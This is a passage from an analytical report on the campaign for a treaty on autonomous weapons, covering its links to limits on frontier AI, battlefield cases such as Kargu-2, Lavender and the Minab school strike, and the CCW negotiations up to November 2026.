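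Founders Pledge now points to a success for this approach. It helped fund US–Chinese talks on AI before Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Lerner credits the commitment to years of patient work of this kind. As a funder, Founders Pledge has an obvious interest in that explanation, and the timing alone doesn't show that the talks led to the commitment. The commitment also limits the use of AI in only one military task, so it doesn't show that Ruhl's approach can lead to limits on how companies train models.

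### What FLI asked for later

By 2025 Aguirre was arguing directly for limits on advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* proposed that governments cap both the total computation that goes into any model, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the speed at which models run. Developers of the most dangerous systems would need licences and be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. The United States, China and other countries would agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They could check on one another because only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

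These are limits on development, and enforcing them depends on chips and courts rather than on anything negotiators in Geneva might build. Aguirre thought they lacked political will, which would come when people understood what AGI meant. He expected that to take either an intense campaign about AGI itself or a serious disaster caused by AI. In 2020 he had hoped that success on weapons would make such limits easier to achieve.

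He kept some of the language of the weapons debate. He wanted companies to build "Tool AI", systems guaranteed to stay under meaningful human control, the standard that Article 36 had proposed for weapons. But he defined that control more technically. People would make the important decisions, and where a system acted by itself, its makers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that figure.

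Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, likewise extended the demand for human control beyond weapons. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he wrote that all AI systems should be under meaningful human control, especially those that could be used to kill, and called for a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons.

FLI still wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on these weapons to begin in November. That same week it published a separate statement on the race to superintelligence. It no longer appears to be waiting for a weapons treaty before demanding limits on advanced AI.

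### Four accounts of the weapons campaign's effect

Aguirre's argument and the objections to it suggest four accounts of how the weapons campaign might have affected limits on frontier AI.

According to the pathway account, Aguirre was broadly right, and something carried over from weapons to frontier AI. It might be an institution, such as a forum where rivals are used to negotiating, a group of supporters who came to the subject through killer robots and stayed, or a rule, such as requiring human control. Supporters and rules could carry over even if the treaty failed.

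The confinement account extends Aguirre's complaint about civilian bodies. If those bodies exclude military AI and weapons talks exclude all other AI, governments can spend years in Geneva discussing the dangers of AI without addressing how companies train models. Supporters may also come to think of dangerous AI as a kind of weapon and ask only for limits on its use.

On the independence account, the two efforts had separate causes. Weapons campaigners reacted to drones and to the history of landmines, while the people who wanted limits on frontier AI reacted to the models themselves. Some people joined both because they were already worried about AI in general.

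The discouragement account comes from FLI's position in 2020, when Jones wrote that if countries could not avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it was "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI. Anyone who believed that would lose hope for limits on AGI if the treaty failed.

These accounts predict different things.

| Account | What should have happened | What would count against it |
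|---|---|---|
| **Pathway** | People, institutions or wording moved from weapons to frontier AI, and those involved credit the earlier work | Campaigns for frontier limits that borrowed nothing from the weapons campaign |
| **Confinement** | Officials ruled general-purpose AI out of scope in weapons talks, and treaty supporters asked only for use limits | Treaty supporters who went on to demand development limits |
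| **Independence** | Demands for frontier limits rose after new models or AI accidents, whatever was happening in Geneva | Officials or researchers who took up frontier limits because of their work on weapons |
| **Discouragement** | After setbacks in Geneva, supporters asked for less on frontier AI and opponents cited the failure | Demands on frontier AI that grew while the treaty stalled |

More than one account could be true at once. For example, the weapons campaign might have brought in researchers who later worked on frontier AI, while diplomats kept the two subjects apart.

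The pathway and independence accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because both allow for people who support both causes. FLI, for example, has campaigned for a weapons treaty and for limits on AGI, but its concern about advanced AI led it towards weapons at least as much as the other way round. It was set up to deal with large-scale risks from technology, and Aguirre described the AGI argument for a treaty as particularly important to the institute. Better evidence for a pathway would be a government, researcher or company that cared about weapons first and became concerned about frontier AI because of what it had learned from the weapons issue.

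FLI's record is better evidence against the discouragement account. The treaty was still unfinished in 2025, and Aguirre responded by asking for stricter limits on AI than FLI had sought in 2020. But a committed organisation is the least likely to be discouraged, and governments and donors with less at stake are more likely to show it.

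## Has battlefield use given the campaign identifiable victims?

In 2017 the campaigners at Article 36 had no victims to speak for, because nobody had yet used the weapons they opposed. Since then, campaigners, journalists and UN investigators have linked AI or autonomy to attacks in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran. Hundreds of people died in those attacks, but Stop Killer Robots would have to show that a weapon chose the target before it could use their deaths as landmine campaigners used mine injuries.

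| Kind of system | Case | What the software did | What people did | Reported harm | Did autonomy cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapon (disputed)** | Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | May have found and attacked targets without a data link | Programmed and launched it | Attacks on convoys and retreating troops, no confirmed death | Unknown |
| **Remotely piloted drone** | Ukrainian raid on Russian airbases, 2025 | Could finish an attack if the signal failed | Chose the targets | Strikes on airbases | Present, but people chose the targets |
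| **Drone, presumably remotely piloted** | Sudan, 2026 | Nothing reported | Presumably chose the targets | At least 19 dead in one weekend | No evidence that it did |
| **Decision-support system** | Target lists, Gaza, from 2023 | Marked people as suspected militants | Approved the strikes, reportedly in seconds | Many deaths, number due to software unknown | Probably contributed |
| **Decision-support system** | Maven, Minab, Iran, 2026 | Listed a school as a military target | Left the record uncorrected and approved the strike | About 157 dead, mostly children | Old data was the main cause, and reliance on software probably contributed |

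### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognised government fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that piloted drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

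The panel did not establish which kind of drone hit which convoy. It attributed no deaths to the Kargu-2, though some readers thought it had. A press article reproduced in an ICRC casebook quotes the panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's report, that phrase refers to losses of the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems, not people.

The panel's evidence is also hard to check. Its account of the fighting as a whole cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. An operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack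 Drone* (2021), treated the episode as only a possible use of autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots was less careful. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the panel's sentence about fighters who were "hunted down" but cut the words about piloted drones, which presented the use of autonomous weapons as a fact when it was one of two possibilities.

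### Drones in Ukraine and Sudan

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones to attack airbases deep inside Russia that housed long-range bombers. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* highlights the drones' terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last part of the flight. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could keep tracking its target and strike even if Russian jamming cut the radio link.

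The raid was therefore not an autonomous attack under the ICRC's definition. Terminal guidance could still cause harm if, for example, the software lost a military lorry behind trees and locked onto a bus on the other side. Its mistake would kill the passengers, even though the weapon was outside the definition. Project Ploughshares doesn't describe such a case, but it quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, telling a newspaper, "We strive for full autonomy."

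People who write about drones often treat them all as autonomous. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, begins with the growing use of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in several wars. He cites the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, and a UN statement that drone attacks in Sudan had reportedly killed at least 19 people, including 10 children, in a single weekend. A Sudanese official put the toll of another drone attack at more than 150. Deen gives no evidence that any of these drones chose its own target, and remote pilots could have carried out all of the attacks.

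### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known account of Israel's targeting software comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender misidentified around 3,700 people, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

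The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as databases that help analysts. Neither side has published records that would show which account is correct. If the officers are right, the software probably contributed to deaths, because it suggested targets whom analysts might never have considered and officers barely checked its suggestions. It was still a decision-support system, since an officer approved each strike.

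The campaign has not always distinguished autonomous weapons from other AI tools. In a statement quoted in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024), it cited Israel's reported use of both in Gaza as proof of the harm of speeding up violence "through AI and automation". That phrase covers far more than weapons that select their own targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

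The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the attack. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Because a person orders each strike, Maven is a decision-support system.

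The error that led to the strike was years old. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school building was inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main military database. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays these details from US press reports.

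When the war began, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that the military's specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Three other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

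Sources disagree about how much Maven is to blame. In March 2026, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former officials and people familiar with the bombing who blamed the analysts. They thought the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. By September, US officials were telling reporters that staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on AI. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

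These accounts are compatible. People left a school listed in the database as a naval facility, the software passed the mistake on, and some of its users trusted it to catch errors it may never have been designed to catch. The military could have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps and databases.

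AI probably contributed most through speed. With Maven, work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, according to Bloomberg. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. People had longer than that to decide on each target, because many of them worked at once and they had picked some targets long before. But if a list grows ten times as fast, giving each target the same attention takes roughly ten times as many reviewers.

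The UN mission held people responsible for the strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report: Reasonable Grounds to Believe US Committed War Crimes in Iran*. The existing laws of war already oblige attackers to verify their targets, so the mission did not need a new treaty to reach that finding.

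### How common are autonomous strikes?

Campaigners do not think autonomous strikes are common. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, reported that activists said armed drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out. This low estimate is fairly credible because campaigners have an incentive to report as many cases as they can. The estimate probably leaves out warships' missile-defence guns.

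Other campaigners suggest that the weapons are more common. Human Rights Watch refers to "growing reports" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Project Ploughshares says that loitering munitions capable of finding and striking targets by themselves have already appeared in battle, but a person may have been piloting them at the time. At the November talks in Geneva, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told reporters that "these weapons enable atrocities". Libya is the only one of the five cases in which the weapon may have chosen its own targets, and the panel did not confirm any deaths from it. Tegmark's statement may still be a fair warning about what the weapons could do.

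The true number could be higher than anyone outside the armed forces knows.

### Why proof is hard

Doctors could identify the victims of landmines by their wounds. In a 1991 paper in the *British Medical Journal*, the surgeons Coupland and Korver described 757 patients with mine injuries and found three patterns. People who stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg. Those near a mine that someone else set off had fragment wounds, often in the legs, head or chest. People who had picked a mine up had severe injuries to their hands and face. A surgeon could infer from the wound what had happened without seeing the minefield, and hospitals could count the cases.

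Victims' injuries don't show whether a drone was operating autonomously, and neither does the wreckage. An investigator who finds part of a Kargu-2 in a burnt-out lorry can identify the model and perhaps work out who supplied it, but can't tell from the part whether an operator was flying the drone by hand. Witnesses see the same dive in either mode. Jamming is only a hint of autonomy, since a pilot may have chosen the target before losing the signal.

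The best evidence is in the drone's software and the operator's records, which show who selected the target and when. The army that carried out the attack holds those records, and the attack may have destroyed the drone's memory along with the target. The expert group's draft rules in Geneva would have helped a little because they mentioned traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result. States removed that reference from the final version in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch.

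Even in Minab, where investigators know the building, the missile and the victims, the software's role is uncertain. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Nearly everything the public knows about Maven's role comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to blame the software and others to protect it.

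A campaign that depends on proof of autonomy therefore needs leaks or the cooperation of armies. The landmine campaign needed neither.

### Could autonomy save civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire because it has no life to protect. Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that human soldiers set a low standard, but it didn't measure how well a machine would do.

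Albergotti thinks an AI system would probably have avoided the analysts' mistake at Minab. Software could have compared new satellite images with old ones pixel by pixel and detected the wall and the separate entrance, and even a web search would have found the school. But reviewers generally sent a site for that kind of comparison only if they had already noticed something odd. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can end a company's programme.

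That is a good argument for checking targets with AI, but a weaker one for letting weapons choose them, because an army could run the comparison on every target and still have an officer decide. The technology also has a mixed record. In 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. The software may well have improved since, but armies rarely publish such results.

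The number of mistaken strikes also depends on how many targets are hit, not just on accuracy per strike. If analysts approve 100 targets a week and get 4% of them wrong, they make four mistakes. If software halves the error rate to 2% but raises the number of targets to 1,000, the army makes 20. Albergotti concedes that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Supporters could answer that more strikes might end a war sooner and save lives overall. The war on Iran is a poor example of that, because the coalition had hit 13,000 targets after a month and the fighting was still going on nine months after it began.

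Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make those errors faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies don't build them. If he is right, autonomy could in principle reduce civilian harm, but armies are not buying it for that purpose.

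### What the deaths are evidence of

The campaign now has identifiable victims, but the clearest examples were killed in strikes that a person approved. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the attack on Minab or, if the officers' account is correct, the strikes in Gaza. These deaths support the campaign's broader argument for meaningful human control, because formal approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it has no time or reason to doubt the software. To draw fully on these cases, campaigners would have to call for rules on decision-support systems as well.

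The deaths are weaker evidence for limits on frontier AI. Minab is the closest case, because Maven contained Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of these reports traces the mistake about the school to Claude.

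A plausible argument for development limits is that more capable models will let armies process more intelligence and attack faster, leaving even less time for checks. But armies can also gain speed from narrower software, such as programs that only recognise objects in images. A cap on the computation used to train a model would not have corrected the entry for the school. A limit on use would have addressed the failure directly if it had required officers to recheck any target with old intelligence and given them the time to do it.

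The strike on Minab is not evidence for or against the dangers that mainly worry people who want limits on AI development, such as engineered pathogens or models that escape their developers' control.

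## How far has the treaty effort got, and what stopped it?

When parties to the CCW first met in Geneva in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, nobody had reported an attack with one. More than a hundred countries have taken part in the talks, according to Reuters (2026). By November 2026, a majority of the CCW's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. That month's review conference gave them a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument that may never be legally binding.

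### From 2014 to the failed conference of 2021

The CCW's parties last completed a new protocol in 2003. Their first talks on autonomous weapons were informal, and an expert group took over in 2017. In 2019, governments agreed on guiding principles. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* mentions the principles that the laws of war continue to apply and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. Both were easy to accept because they didn't specify what a designer or commander would have to do differently.

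The parties hold a review conference every five years. Campaigners wanted the December 2021 conference to open treaty negotiations, but Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, as The Japan Times (2021) reported. Russia has taken most of the blame for later setbacks, but it was clearly not the only obstacle.

In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so this wording let opponents of a treaty help write the text without conceding that it would become one.

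### Votes in New York

Governments that wanted to go faster also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can pass a resolution without unanimous support. The Assembly's First Committee votes on each disarmament resolution in the autumn, and the plenary votes on the same text some weeks later. Every UN member can vote both times, and the totals differ partly because attendance varies.

| Year | What the resolution was for | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for) |
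|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Gathering countries' views for a report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152 |
| **2024** | Holding talks in New York open to all countries | 161–3–13 | 166 |
| **2025** | Completing the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164 |
| **2026** | Moving to negotiations on an instrument | 163–5–9 | Due in December |

The 2023 resolution was the Assembly's first on the subject, as Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) noted. It was modest but contentious. Delegates voted separately on parts of it 11 times before approving the whole, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution, and China, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained.

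The later resolutions were more ambitious. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported that the New York talks would include every country for the first time. Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) explained that five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes in the plenary, raising the total from 161 to 166. The lower plenary figure for 2023 probably also reflects absences more than changes of mind.

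In 2025 the committee backed the expert group's work with 156 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The plenary passed the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

The United States voted for the resolution in 2023, but on 29 October 2026 it was one of five countries that voted against, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

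Assembly resolutions don't oblige the CCW to do anything. The 163 countries that voted yes in 2026 called for negotiations on "an instrument" and left its legal status open, so not all of them were asking for a treaty.

### How many countries want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists give several figures for the treaty's supporters, and the figures measure different things. The largest, 130, comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team. It is a running total of countries that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument at any time since monitoring began. Figures such as "more than 100" and "about 127" seem to be rounded or earlier versions of this total.

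Stop Killer Robots published a lower figure halfway through the November 2026 conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is most likely lower because it covers only CCW parties or countries that took a position at the conference, while the running total also includes countries outside the CCW.

The most important figure for negotiations is the number of countries willing to start from the expert group's text, which has risen from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76. Twenty-six countries joined in March 2026, when the African Group made a joint statement, and four more joined in September. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. But some of the 76 have not said they want a legally binding result, so they can't all be counted as supporters of a treaty.

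The countries that spoke most were more divided. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries spoke at least five times at the March session. Thirteen of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often. At the final session in September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the last morning. A count of supporters does not reflect these differences in participation, since it gives equal weight to a government that signs a joint statement and one that disputes the text in detail.

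### Prohibitions and regulations

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group from 2024 and gave it successive drafts of a document known as the rolling text. The drafts took a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, with limits on such things as the type of target and the area and duration of an attack.

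The prohibited tier would include a loitering munition that searches for vehicles across a whole province for two days and whose users cannot predict what it will hit. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship would stay lawful, but its crew would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off. The munition over the wooded road would probably be in the regulated tier if it searched a small area briefly and the officer had good reason to think no civilians were there.

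This approach has helped build the majority, because a government that wants some weapons banned can support the same text as one that wants to keep its missile defences. Negotiators also don't have to list every machine they mean to forbid. But if the prohibited tier contains only weapons that cannot comply with existing law, it forbids little that is not already illegal. The ICRC's proposal to ban weapons triggered by the presence of a person would add a new prohibition, because it would apply even when the target was a soldier whom the enemy could lawfully attack.

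In den Bosch had warned in March that consensus would be hard to reach even on non-binding elements, according to Al-Monitor (2026). But when he presented the group's report, he said the group had adopted it by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

Human Rights Watch reports that negotiators narrowed the text's scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone, which leaves out human rights law, the main body of law on how police may use force. They also removed a reference to ethics and the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable and explainable. Human Rights Watch still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

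### Why some governments object

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. At the September session, Türkiye's delegate opposed using the group's work as the starting point for a binding treaty, or even as a step towards one, according to the United Nations transcript.

This argument would be stronger if governments agreed on what existing law requires. The ICRC thinks IHL already obliges commanders to confine autonomous weapons to narrow conditions, while Russia wants each state to decide what control means. A treaty that only codified the ICRC's interpretation would contain no new principle, but it would settle that dispute against Russia, which may be a good reason for Russia to oppose it.

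A more basic objection is that limits could take away a military advantage. In a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that human control was the priority for many delegations, but added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the remark and also notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. A government that expects to lead in a weapon, or is using drones in a war it has not won, has little reason to accept limits that its rivals might ignore.

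Objectors have also said that nobody can regulate a weapon that states have not defined. This was a fair point for most of the talks, but it has been weaker since the expert group adopted its working characterization in September 2026. However, states can agree more easily on a characterization for discussion than on a definition that decides which of their weapons are illegal.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

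The CCW was in trouble before the review conference opened. According to Stop Killer Robots, its parties struggled in November 2025 to find a country willing to chair their annual meeting, and cut it to half an hour of administrative decisions. A year later, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and the session stopped if any party complained about what they said. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia's target was the European Union, an observer that often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to Russia's conditions.

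The conference had two plans for negotiations to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of talks in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, then proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, which added only five days of talks but gave reluctant governments an extra year.

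Russia again objected to the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority supported a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries still wanted the one-year deadline. The table tracks the wording from that point, as Løvold reported it.

| When | Wording under discussion | What treaty supporters had lost |
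|---|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The one-year deadline |
| **Thursday evening** | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Agreement on any of the main terms |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" IHL | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| **Friday night** | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A guarantee that the result would be a protocol |
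| **Later that night** | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The mention of binding elements |
| **Saturday, 3:30** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed on. The "framework protocol" was an attempt at compromise, but hardly anyone knew what it meant, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. During the night supporters briefly got an ordinary "protocol" back into the text, then gave it up.

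Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. A diplomat who says his government won't let him compromise can ask everyone else to make concessions, and they can't easily check whether he is telling the truth.

Supporters were in a weak position because the expert group's mandate expired in 2026. Without a new decision, the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons, which would have suited Russia because it wanted no new rules. So each time Russia rejected a word, supporters had to choose between a weaker text and possibly no text. They made repeated concessions, and Russia could wait for more.

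Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate for less than a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Supporters of a treaty accepted such a mandate at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. They had a veto too, but any country that used it would have taken the blame for ending the talks.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome, although in his account of the last hours Russia rejects the final wording. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other sources confirm the main change. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He still expected the coming talks to work out which weapons to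 forbid and which to regulate, so the two-tier approach may survive even though the wording for it is gone.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", the Associated Press reports. She accepted that people could view it favourably or unfavourably, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The wording gives her view some support, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself by 2028. The talks will also last two years instead of the five the United States wanted, and the United States did not get a promise that the result would be voluntary.

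Any one country can still block every step, including a decision to make the instrument binding. The expert group needed three years to agree on a non-binding text. The same governments are unlikely to find a binding one easier to agree on unless one of the main opponents changes its policy.

### Voluntary declarations

Transformer's article attributes part of the slow progress to the belief that states must either negotiate a treaty or do nothing. They could instead make a political declaration, which is quicker to write and needs no ratification. A government that fears legal limits may be willing to sign one.

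The best-known attempt is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They deal with military AI in general, so they can also cover decision-support systems, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. According to Hiebert, China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, more than 60 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain, signed its "Pathways to Action", and China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused.

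The third declaration drew on an expert commission's report that called for human responsibility at every stage from design to use, and for a rule that AI may never authorise a nuclear strike. These demands may have deterred some governments. The US government had also changed since Seoul and begun removing what it regarded as bureaucratic barriers to military AI.

The summits have lost the main advantage of a voluntary approach, which is that powerful countries might take part. Hiebert thinks middle powers should keep developing a code of conduct anyway, so that it is ready if the major powers become interested again. That is a reasonable use of the summits, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons now.

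### A treaty outside the consensus rule

Treaty supporters have one way to start negotiations inside the CCW by majority. Under Article 8, a country can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts that majority at 65 and notes that the conference would be open to all states. The 70 parties that accept the expert group's text would be enough to require a conference.

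But they would have to agree to use the procedure, and so far most have talked about negotiating by the CCW's usual methods. A majority can start negotiations this way, but Russia and the United States could also attend the conference, and the majority would still have to win a dispute over how the conference adopts its text.

The other possibility is to leave the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. The political scientist Charli Carpenter expected this to happen after the 2021 conference, with the next treaty meeting held elsewhere. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, she argued that campaigners had never needed to persuade the countries with a veto. They went to Geneva, she wrote, to meet diplomats, refine their arguments and recruit friendly governments, and a public failure would help them by showing which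 countries were blocking a treaty.

Governments continued to meet in Geneva instead. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties left the Geneva talks after one disappointing review conference each, in 1996 and 2006, but supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have stayed through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Carpenter thought the campaign lacked a government willing to organise and pay for separate talks, as Canada had done for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. The lack of such a government probably explains much of the delay.

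Carpenter named Austria and New Zealand as possible hosts, and both were among the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation in 2026. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the two earlier treaties. The talks in New York have already brought in countries that don't belong to the CCW.

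A separate treaty could be stronger, because its supporters could set their own voting rules and ban weapons that target people, but the main military powers may not join. Carpenter accepts that many of the countries that matter have not joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but she argues that both treaties changed how even non-members behave.

That effect may be weaker for autonomous weapons. Autonomous strikes are so hard to prove that a government outside the treaty could carry them out with little risk of exposure. It could also say it prefers to work through the CCW, where talks will continue until 2028. Those talks also give other governments a reason to wait if they would like a separate treaty but want the major powers to join it.

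## Can the laws of war reach the development of general-purpose AI?

The laws of war mostly can't reach the development of general-purpose AI. International humanitarian law (IHL) can bar an army from using a weapon that contains a general-purpose model, and it requires many states to check such a weapon while they are still developing it. But it doesn't require anyone to restrict the training of the model itself, unless a state is having the model built for war.

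### When the laws of war apply

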